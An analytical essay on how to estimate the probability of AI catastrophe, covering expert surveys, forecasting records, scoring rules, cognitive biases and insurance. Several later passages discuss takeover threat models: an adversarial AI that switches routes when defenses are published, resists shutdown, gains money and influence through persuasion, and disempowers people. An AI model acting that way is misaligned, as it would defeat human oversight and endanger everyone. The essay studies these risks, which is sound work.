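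Only 15% of the researchers replied, and critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the suspicion, but it raises doubts about the quality of the answers, since these people gave the same median as respondents overall. AI Impacts also warns that many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind rather than death, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

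The choice of respondents can matter far more than it did there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when people at a Harvard talk were asked almost the same question before it began, their median answer was near 50%.

The format of the question can matter even more. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median 2% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers told people about rare dangers, including lightning, which kills about one person in 300,000, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The lightning example probably pulled people toward tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may also pull them toward numbers between 1 and 100. AI Impacts doubts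 that the percentage format inflated its own respondents' answers, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. That seems right for AI researchers. For the general public, the two answers are so far apart that neither is good evidence of what people believe.

### Estimates from 2026

The most useful recent figures come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 5% by 2050 for a catastrophe of that size, but they were different people, so the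 lower figure does not mean experts have become less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
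|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. The experts think smaller disasters are much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70%.

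It is harder to learn how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. In an early report, the institute gave 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario, but its survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. A person could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

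Some prominent researchers give much higher estimates than the panel. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

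These estimates differ in what they cover. A takeover might not kill anyone, and Williams's figure assumes that governments and companies fail to act. The periods also differ, and adjusting for them makes the disagreement larger. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would come to at least 1% a year, Williams's to about 33%, and the expert panel's 2% by 2050 to less than 0.1%.

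Hubinger and Christiano know far more than most of the panel about how developers train these systems, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who think a danger is severe have more reason to work on it and to talk about it in public, so a list of expert quotations will exaggerate how worried researchers are on average. The quotations do show that some people within the field are worried.

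### Predictions that have come due

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's 2022 predictions with what happened on the first 38 questions to reach their deadlines. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, to that result and AI's actual results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

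Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one exception, a benchmark on which models achieved less than forecasters expected. Epoch AI thinks this may have been chance.

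Someone who thought catastrophe unlikely because powerful AI was far away should now be more worried, but this change is small compared with the disagreement about the risk. The expert panel's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI this century. In that study, the institute's best short-term test of the disagreement was a question that will be answered by 2030, and the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

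Accuracy on short-term questions has not helped identify whose long-term estimates to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate.

AI models also make such forecasts. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models research the probability of various catastrophes and give new estimates every week. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) notes that the models can answer the same question for many periods and levels of harm without fatigue. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well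 this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. Questions about extinction are among the least ordinary, and the models have no more past cases to learn from than people do.

### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by pointing to a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for extinction by AI.

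A reference class is a set of similar past events. Car insurers, for example, use accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. These provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may not give a reliable estimate. Titotal takes more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a power law, and extends the curve until an attack kills everyone, which gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. But the largest attacks in the data are only about a thousand times deadlier than the smallest, and an attack that killed everyone would be another 10 million times deadlier. If the curve bends down very slightly beyond the data, the true probability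 could be a thousand times lower.

Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than AI risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often to expect large ones, and they can use physics to calculate how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. With AI, the main unknowns are future inventions and how governments and companies will handle them. The written explanations from the 2022 tournament contain little quantitative modeling of what would happen after someone built powerful AI. Forecasters speculated, for example, that AI might look for resources in space and leave humanity alone.

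The remaining reason to trust an estimate would be the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to trusting someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Skill at predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens, so nobody should believe the announcement. They add that people who restrict others' freedom owe them a justification, and that a number without a method behind it is not one.

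### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records cannot be used to identify forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

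Forecasting contests commonly use two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below G's minimum, ε = 0.01, and these events are a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is therefore of the order of ε² and ε³ respectively.

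This advantage is tiny compared with luck. A single score varies by about 0.3, and the luck in an average of N scores shrinks only with the square root of N. The number of forecasts needed is therefore roughly

N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million with the logarithmic score,

N ~ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion with the Brier score.

No human forecaster will ever make that many predictions. But so many are needed because F and G answer different questions, and most of the luck comes from who gets the more predictable ones. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If the organizers asked only about such events, about 1,000 would be enough.

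An institute could ask forecasters a thousand questions about rare events, but finding questions relevant to AI would be harder. A forecaster who gives correct odds for lightning deaths and lottery wins hasn't shown that they can judge whether a superintelligence would obey people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check the forecasts that matter here, but this is more because there is no reference class of similar past events than because scoring requires so many questions.

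They also suspect that the errors mostly make the estimates too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Titotal adds that modesty can lead to bad estimates. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might feel it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so put the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is 700 times too high.

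Another of their reasons is less convincing. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to report something near the top of their range. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note, the rule actually rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. That average is the right number for a cost-benefit calculation, even if it looks strange as a summary of someone's opinion.

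### Replies to the critics

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone makes forecasts, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that a number is easier to discuss than a word that readers interpret differently. Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, also thinks it is often most useful to know how people would change their estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the sceptic might raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who already expected the attack, might go up only to 10.2%.

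The example also shows that giving numbers can expose a contradiction that the word "negligible" would hide, though Hickman does not mention this. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction by this route alone. That is ten times the sceptic's original estimate for all routes combined, so the sceptic's estimates contradict each other.

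Hickman also describes a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Commentators disagreed, and one headline two weeks before the invasion said it would not happen. Metaculus forecasters gave it 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Their estimates were more useful than the headlines. A study of about a million forecasts and prediction-market contracts likewise found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, although EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. But extinction lacks the many precedents that wars have, and a question about it would not be settled within three months, as the Ukraine question was.

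A stronger reply is that governments have to decide what to do about AI even if the estimates are unreliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch. As with AI, they had no large statistical trials to rely on, but the people in charge still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is low or the available measures are poor.

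The critics' doubts apply to low estimates as much as to high ones. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be so sure that restricting AI development would increase the risk when they had just argued that nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. This principle is reasonable for a court or a legislature, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. A person who might be killed by someone else's AI system could also ask for a justification for that risk.

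Another reader raised a problem that better forecasts would not solve. Suppose an asteroid is on course for Earth, and everyone is sure that a space agency will deflect it. The probability of disaster is then close to zero, but only because of the deflection, and canceling it would be a terrible mistake. Forecasts of AI catastrophe similarly include whatever the forecaster expects companies and governments to do. The input to Jones's model is the risk without extra spending, which can't be read off survey answers about the overall probability. Conditional questions help with this. Williams's 70% is at least conditional on nobody regulating AI or slowing it down, while most of the other figures have no such condition stated.

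How much the errors matter depends on the decision. In Growiec and Prettner's central case, society should develop transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If the forecasts were about that risk, society should go ahead on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%, and no survey is accurate enough to distinguish the two. But Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Even if the total risk were only 0.1%, the money would need to remove only about 1.5% of it. Rough estimates are adequate for that kind of decision, provided they are not wrong by a factor of a thousand.

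### When a reassuring argument is wrong

Estimates that come with a careful argument can also mislead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were interested in scientific reports that a disaster is almost impossible, such as those on whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. A report of this kind gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader wants the probability of disaster, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

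P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is not. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the reader's overall estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

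A 1-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and most serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the right dose. A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

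The flaw can be in the theory behind an argument, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Titotal gives an example of a bad model with good arithmetic. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied the six chances together, which does give about 2%. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so Silver should not have multiplied the chances as if the stages were independent.

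The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Ord and colleagues say so themselves, noting that doubt about an argument raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. Suppose a sceptic argues that the risk from AI is 0.1% because the world changes slowly. If there is a 10% chance that this reasoning is wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the formula gives

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

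Now suppose a worried person reaches 25% through a long chain of reasoning. If there is an even chance that some step fails, and the risk would then be 1%, the formula gives

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 1% = 13%.

Doubt multiplies the sceptic's estimate by almost six, which adds only half a percentage point, and halves the worried person's, which removes 12 points. The change in expected loss depends on the change in percentage points, so doubting the alarming argument affects the value of mitigation far more than doubting the reassuring one. The two estimates still differ about 22-fold, down from 250-fold.

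Anyone who uses the formula has to guess how large the risk is if the argument fails, and no model can supply that number, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Applying the formula to a forecast can also count the same doubts twice. A physicist's one in a billion is the output of a calculation, but a superforecaster's 0.38% is an overall judgment, and a careful forecaster will already have allowed for being wrong. The formula is most useful against people who say that an AI catastrophe is impossible or certain, and it changes little for someone who has already settled on a few percent.

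### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends adding two numbers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The first, belief, is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The second, plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not happen.

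Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Only one face certainly has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show one is 1/6. Two faces certainly do not, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to name one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. That answer assumes the hidden faces are like the visible ones.

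For AI, Lohn would describe an expert's opinion with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

p = C / (C + N).

Very different opinions can lead to the same probability, as the last two rows show.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
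|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

A survey would record the same answer from two experts who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%, even if one understood the risk far better. One might understand it as well as a gambler understands a fair die, and think that catastrophe will probably not happen. The other might know almost nothing, and say 25% only because a quarter of the little evidence they have points to catastrophe.

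Lohn also shows that the sceptical and worried groups in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief. If the sceptics' numbers were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, their probability would be 0.1%. If the worried group's were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, theirs would be 25%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. But the two groups probably differed about the evidence for catastrophe too, because the worried participants thought that more intelligent species had often wiped out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics did not find such arguments persuasive.

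The new numbers also have problems. The second expert's 25% comes from Lohn's rule for turning the three numbers into a probability, which ignores I (ignorance). Another common rule splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and would give that expert 49.9%. Combining experts' opinions is even harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard methods the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

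Belief and Plausibility also cannot replace probability in the insurance argument, because the argument requires one number to multiply by the loss. If a government used Plausibility as that number, it would treat almost every unprecedented danger as nearly certain, because there is rarely much evidence against something that has never happened. Using Belief instead, it would ignore the same dangers until it had evidence for them, which could be too late.

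Lohn's more modest practical advice is that policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. The answers would help them decide whether to wait. Another year of research would hardly change the first expert's 25% but could move the second expert's almost anywhere, so a delay that produced good evidence would be much more useful to someone who shared the second expert's view.

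## Why specific routes to catastrophe are hard to imagine

People often start judging the risk of an AI catastrophe by imagining how one might happen. Psychologists have found this method unreliable, because a detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, while causes that nobody mentions get too little weight. There is also no past AI catastrophe to correct these errors, and the danger may come from a system that chooses its own methods. The lack of a convincing pathway is therefore only weak evidence that AI is safe. It is a better objection to the claim that AI will kill everyone, since that requires far more to happen than a lesser disaster does.

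### Details that make a forecast seem likelier

A story cannot be more probable than any one of the events in it. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because B happens in every case where both happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule when A looks like a cause of B.

In April 1982, 245 students in British Columbia answered questions about events that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake.

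Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47%, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year.

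Each person in these groups saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the results don't show which estimate was wrong. The earthquake story may have pushed estimates too high, or the students who were asked about floods in general may have forgotten about earthquakes and answered too low. Similarly, someone whose estimate of AI risk rises after reading a detailed scenario can't be sure whether the scenario reminded them of a real danger or was just well told.

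Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause most often made an event seem more likely when the cause was reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. In one test, students judged it more likely that a secretive businessman under police investigation had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. Adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a forecast that Americans would use 30% less oil had a smaller effect, perhaps because most people would think of prices anyway. The average probability estimate rose from 0.22% to 0.36%. An ingenious AI scenario is closer to the murder example, since readers are unlikely to have thought of its mechanism themselves.

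People are less likely to judge a combination of two things more common than one of them alone when they count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group a higher figure. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did so, and 11% did when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Shulman and Thornley put AI risk into this form by imagining a set of worlds in which their program prevents a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. This framing may prevent simple contradictions, but nobody can survey those worlds to check the count.

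### Causes that nobody lists

Engineers use fault trees to organize the ways a system could fail. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel supply and the ignition, and a last branch for everything else. If someone deletes the ignition branch, the estimate for "everything else" should rise, because it now has to cover ignition faults. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reported that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. People also judged a branch more important when it was split in two, even though the two branches together covered the same faults as the original.

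A list of AI dangers can mislead in the same ways. If it has separate entries for engineered viruses, nerve agents and attacks on power grids, but only one for loss of control over AI systems, deliberate misuse will look like the main danger. A list with one entry for misuse and several for loss of control will give the opposite impression. With either list, readers will think too little about the dangers it leaves out.

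Naming a cause can make people value insurance against part of a risk more than insurance against all of it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that people's hypothetical insurance choices violated basic laws of probability. People would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from all causes, which include terrorism. They would also pay more for hospital cover against "any disease or accident" than for cover "for any reason".

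There are two explanations for the flight insurance result. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, thinks that naming terrorism made the risk easier to imagine and so made it seem larger. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, thinks the word evoked such vivid images of disaster that people stopped considering how likely it was. The hospital example favors Hogarth's explanation, since listing causes seems to raise estimates even when the wording ("any disease or accident") is not vivid or frightening.

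Insurers themselves once overlooked terrorism. Early American property policies covered only the causes they named, but from the 1930s insurers moved to "all perils" policies, which cover every cause that they do not specifically exclude. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, write the chance that an insurer must pay as

P = p_K + p_U,

where p_K is the chance of a loss from known, listed causes and p_U is the chance of a loss from all the others. An insurer could estimate p_U from its past payments for unlisted causes. Those payments had been small, so insurers charged almost nothing for this part of the cover and set aside no reserves for it. Then the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused about $40 billion in insured losses.

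People could already imagine terrorism before then. A bomb at the World Trade Center had killed six people in 1993 and caused $725 million in insured damage, and private insurers in South Africa and Northern Ireland had stopped covering terrorism in the 1970s. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that American insurers treated any probability below some threshold as zero. If so, publishing a scenario is not enough to make people take a danger seriously, because they can know about it and still leave it out of their calculations.

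Buyers of the old policies could claim for the attacks even though no contract had mentioned them. Some measures against AI catastrophe also protect against dangers that nobody specified in advance. The ability to shut down a malfunctioning system is useful whatever has gone wrong with it, as long as the system cannot resist. By contrast, a rule against helping users make nerve agents covers only that danger.

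### Dismissing a rare loss or overpaying

Even when people know the exact probability of a rare loss, they disagree widely about what to do. Sunstein cites a 1993 experiment by Gary McClelland and colleagues, in which people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The chance of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, again at 1%, and found the same split, which lasted through 50 rounds of bidding.

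*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with much larger sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. The probability of an AI catastrophe is very ambiguous, so this result suggests that many people would support paying something to reduce it. But if their answers were similarly split, the average might be far from what almost any of them would pay.

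Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people neglect probability. In the study he relies on most, people said how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might cost them $20 or give them a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Possible outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

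The payment to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold, but the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Sunstein then asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, the average payment rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly, and by 81% if it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment adds little to the evidence about emotion.

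The students' answers are better evidence that people have trouble with small probabilities in general. With the plain description, they would pay an average of $71.25 to eliminate a risk of 1 in a million and $194.44 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the cancer is always fatal, those answers imply a value of a statistical life of $71 million and $19 million. A government that asked people how much they would pay to avoid AI extinction could get very different values for a life by changing the size of the risk in the question.

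Neglecting probability can also make people too relaxed. Sunstein reports that when people heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. He thinks individuals can often sensibly ignore very small risks, but governments should do better, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 matters when 200 million people face it. Such a risk would kill 400 of them on average. He also accepts that concentrating on the worst case can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities. People disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so it is unfair to accuse everyone who worries about the worst case of neglecting probability.

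### No precedent, and an opponent that adapts

Hogarth points out that people learn to fear dangers they or others have experienced, and can judge new ones only by imagination. Societies have usually made technology safer after accidents. They limited how many people a building could hold after fires had killed crowds, and learned how much weight bridges could carry partly from collapses. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew commercially for about 25 years without a fatal accident, and engineers redesigned parts of it only after a crash that nobody had imagined.

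Smaller AI accidents may teach useful lessons, but they may also lead people to watch for a repeat of the last accident. When a system causes harm because it is confused, people learn little about what a more capable system would do on purpose.

A highly capable AI with harmful goals might change its plans to get around defenses, as terrorists do and natural disasters do not. Hogarth warned that terrorists could create methods nobody was yet aware of, and such an AI might find methods that no human planner would think of. If people published a list of the routes they were guarding, the AI could read it and choose another.

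It is harder to learn from scenarios of AI catastrophe than from scenarios of earthquakes, because an adversarial AI can switch to another route when one is blocked. Engineers who reinforce the weakest part of a bridge can expect the bridge to be safer. Against an adversary, reinforcing the weakest point helps only to the extent that the next weakest point is harder to attack. Someone estimating the risk must therefore judge all the options open to the AI, when the scenarios they can think of may be a small and unrepresentative share of them.

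People who do think of a plausible route may have good reasons to keep it to themselves. A workable plan for killing millions of people could help a terrorist now, and if it is published online, it may also become training data for later AI systems. For these reasons, some people who worry about extinction have refused to discuss specific methods.

Keeping a catastrophe scenario secret protects the public but makes the argument harder to assess. An outsider cannot distinguish someone who is hiding a good scenario from someone who has none, so a claim to have one should hardly change the outsider's estimate. A writer can often safely explain what resources an AI would need, how it might obtain them and where people could intervene, while leaving out the biology or chemistry. Independent specialists could read the rest in private and publish only their judgment of whether the scenario would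 work.

More ordinary reasons also help explain why so few people have written detailed scenarios. The work takes a long time, and every specific story is almost certain to be wrong. Expert readers will find mistakes and may treat them as refuting the whole concern. Vague writers avoid this problem, but they give readers nothing to check. Tversky and Kahneman's results make it harder to decide how much detail to include, because each detail that makes a story more persuasive also makes it less probable.

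### The chess analogy

People who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity often compare the contest to chess. A beginner playing the former world champion Magnus Carlsen cannot predict Carlsen's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing. On this view, people can predict that a superintelligence would win even though they cannot say exactly how.

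Chess ratings show how such a prediction works. A player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about 0.91 per game, and one who is 800 points ahead about 0.99. The formula uses nothing except earlier results, so it predicts the winner without predicting a single move. The analogy is therefore a sound reply to anyone who thinks that a disaster is impossible just because nobody can describe it.

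The rating formula works because both players have played many games under the same rules. No such record exists for humanity and a superintelligence, so nobody can calculate D. Chess players also begin with equal forces, see the whole board and need nothing from outside it. If Carlsen began without his queen and both rooks, a good amateur might well beat him. The important question about AI is how large a material disadvantage superior intelligence can overcome, and the analogy assumes an answer by starting both sides with equal forces.

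An AI could begin at a great disadvantage. The world's 8 billion people own the factories, power stations and weapons. To defeat them, the AI would have to cope with machines that break down, deliveries that arrive late and some experiments that take months however clever the experimenter is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", therefore distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A system can be extremely capable without having much power if people limit what it can reach.

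Some definitions of intelligence blur this distinction. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a superintelligence can by definition achieve almost any goal almost anywhere, it can overcome physical and social obstacles. Calling a future system superintelligent then assumes it would have the ability that critics doubt. A system that writes software or proves theorems better than any person would not necessarily be superintelligent in this sense.

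An AI's material disadvantage may also shrink before any conflict begins, because companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems access to money, computers and machinery. A system as persuasive as the most successful politicians, and able to hold a million conversations at once, might get people to do physical work for it. This is a plausible outline of how an AI could gain power over human institutions, but it doesn't explain how the AI would then kill everybody, including people in remote places who might never speak to it.

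Critics have a stronger case when they ask for an explanation of extinction rather than takeover. An AI that controlled governments and armies could cause an existential catastrophe by permanently excluding people from decisions about their future, without having to find every survivor. Extinction requires both the means to kill everyone and a reason to do it. Suppose scientists revived the Neanderthals, made them stronger and cleverer than modern humans, and let their numbers grow until they could win a war. Many people would still ask why the Neanderthals would exterminate humanity instead of trading with it or ruling it.

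The comparison with Neanderthals may make extinction seem less likely than it is, because Neanderthals would need food, air and a climate much like ours. A machine might not need these, and could destroy the conditions for human life while pursuing some other aim. This already describes the start of a route to extinction, and it supports the critics' point that a claim of extinction needs some explanation of means and motive. That explanation does not have to include a sequence of moves.

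Arguments about particular scenarios often make no progress. Someone proposes that an AI could kill everyone with tiny self-replicating machines, a sceptic explains why these would not work, and the first person answers that the machines were only an example. That answer is fair if there are many other routes. But if every example fails on inspection, that is evidence that the remaining routes would fail too.

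How strong that evidence is depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would have a workable route to extinction. Researchers then look for one and find nothing. If they had an even chance of finding a route that really existed, the estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 33%.

If they had only a 5% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall to about 49%. (Both calculations assume that the researchers would never mistake an unworkable route for a workable one.)

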